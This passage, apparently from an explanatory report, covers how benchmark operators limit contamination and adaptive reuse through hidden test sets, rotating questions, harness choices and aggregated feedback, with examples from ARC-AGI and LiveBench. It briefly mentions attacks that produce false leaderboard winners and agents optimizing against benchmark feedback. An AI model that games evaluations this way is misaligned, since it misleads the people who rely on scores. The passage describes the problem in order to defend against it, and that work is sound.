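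Sculley and colleagues acknowledge that years of reuse did surprisingly little damage to older benchmarks, so their argument relies mainly on contamination. They also describe contests that leaked the answers. In a search for signals from extraterrestrial life, the organisers had processed the files in order of their correct labels, so contestants could infer the labels from the timestamps. A hidden final test removes one source of error, but the benchmark can still have other flaws.

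For the first ARC-AGI benchmark, the ARC Prize organisers used the same 100 private tasks in four contests from 2020 to 2024 and gave contestants scores on them during the contests. They estimate that they disclosed about 10,000 scores. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), which uses this case to discuss how other fields should run contests, calls such reporting a "slow information leak". For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers use one set of 120 tasks for scores during a contest and another 120 for the final result, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains.

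*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the final ARC-AGI-2 tasks was 91.25% in the 2026 contest, up from 24.03% the year before. With 120 tasks, the standard error of the 2026 score is about 2.6 points, so luck can't explain much of the improvement, but it could easily determine the order of closely matched teams.

The organisers keep the tasks secret by requiring entries to run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes compressing a model with 176 billion parameters to run on four modest GPUs for 12 hours. The contest can't rank the strongest commercial models because their owners don't provide them to be run offline. A contest also gives results for a single date, and a model released a month later can't be given the same test on equal terms.

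### Hidden questions on a running benchmark

Operators that want to rank commercial models all year have to send their questions to the companies that run those models. *ARC-AGI-3* therefore divides its puzzle games into 25 public ones, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing models through company interfaces, and 55 fully private ones for the contest. The organisers accept a small risk that the semi-private games will leak, though under the stricter rule that Sculley and colleagues propose, those games already count as leaked.

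The public games are deliberately easier than the hidden ones and leave out many of their mechanics, which discourages developers from tuning for the public games. The organisers had researchers build a harness using three public games, then tested it on others the researchers hadn't seen. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another the score stayed at 0%. A contestant in 2026 also found that checks on the public games didn't reliably predict leaderboard scores (ARC Prize, 2026).

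This design makes overfitting harder to detect. If the hidden games are meant to be different, a lower score on them could reflect a reuse gap, a transfer gap or simply harder games. To measure a reuse gap, the operator would need a second hidden set of the same kind that it rarely or never uses for feedback.

Hidden questions also make a benchmark less transparent. Outsiders can't check the questions or answer key for faults like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified by examining individual problems and tests. As a compromise, operators can publish part of the set. Sculley and colleagues give the example of FACTS Grounding, which releases half its questions so that readers can see what the test is like and compare a model's scores on the two halves. Operators can also publish everything once the contest is over, as the organisers of the job-skills contest did. The questions then carry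 the same risks as any other public benchmark.

### Replacing the questions

An operator can instead replace old questions regularly. Sculley and colleagues wrote in 2025 that LiveBench added questions every week from sources such as recent news and research papers, and kept the newest ones unpublished. Frequent replacement limits contamination and adaptive reuse, because what a team learned about the old questions soon stops helping. Arena gets new prompts free from its visitors, but most operators have to pay people to write and check them, and many fields have no steady supply of new questions.

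New questions also make scores harder to compare over time. If a model scores 60% in March and its successor scores 66% in September, the score may be higher because the later questions are easier. The operator can test several old models on each new set and adjust for any change in difficulty, as long as they are still available.

Changing the test procedure, like changing the questions, makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, its organisers planned to test models without a harness, and the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now uses either a standard harness, which lets a model carry its own notes forward, or one that also preserves its earlier reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and 99.9% with the other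 harness, according to EconoTimes (2026). That 37-point difference is far larger than any reuse gap researchers have measured on a well-known benchmark. Models have improved greatly since March, but comparing current scores with the launch scores would exaggerate how much.

Operators should choose new questions without looking at which ones current models get wrong. Some benchmarks collect questions that the latest models get wrong, and *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a proof that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds. This method also puts the models used to select the questions at a disadvantage, because they got some of those questions wrong by chance.

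### Many benchmarks, one number

Two earlier findings seem to support opposite policies. When research agents had to improve on several benchmarks at once, they found safety methods that carried over better, which supports using broad test suites. But publishing a result for every task reveals more about the questions than publishing a single score.

The operator can resolve this conflict by testing many subjects but reporting only one overall result. Suppose a suite has 4,000 questions across ten subjects and a team makes 50 attempts. After each attempt, the operator says only whether the overall score has improved. By the counting bound for adaptive reuse, these 50 yes/no answers allow an error of at most about 7 points in the final overall score, with 95% confidence. If the operator instead gives a separate yes/no answer for each subject, the team receives 500 answers about the same questions,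 and the limit rises to about 21 points.

A team that sees only the overall score can't tell which subject a lucky change helped, so it is less able to combine lucky results from different subjects. It still has a reason to improve on every subject, especially if the operator combines the subject scores with a geometric mean. The Ladder reduces the feedback further by reporting only clear improvements.

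Aggregate feedback doesn't completely solve either problem. In the attacks on four language-model benchmarks, a leaderboard that showed a single score still had false winners in almost half of the trials. The agents in the safety experiments saw their score on every benchmark, so nobody has shown that they would have found equally general methods with only a combined score.

Developers also need detailed results to find a system's faults. They can get these from a separate public set of questions on the same subjects, where they can read every mistake, while the hidden suite returns only the overall result. Users who care about one subject need its score too, and the operator can publish all the subject scores when it retires the hidden questions.
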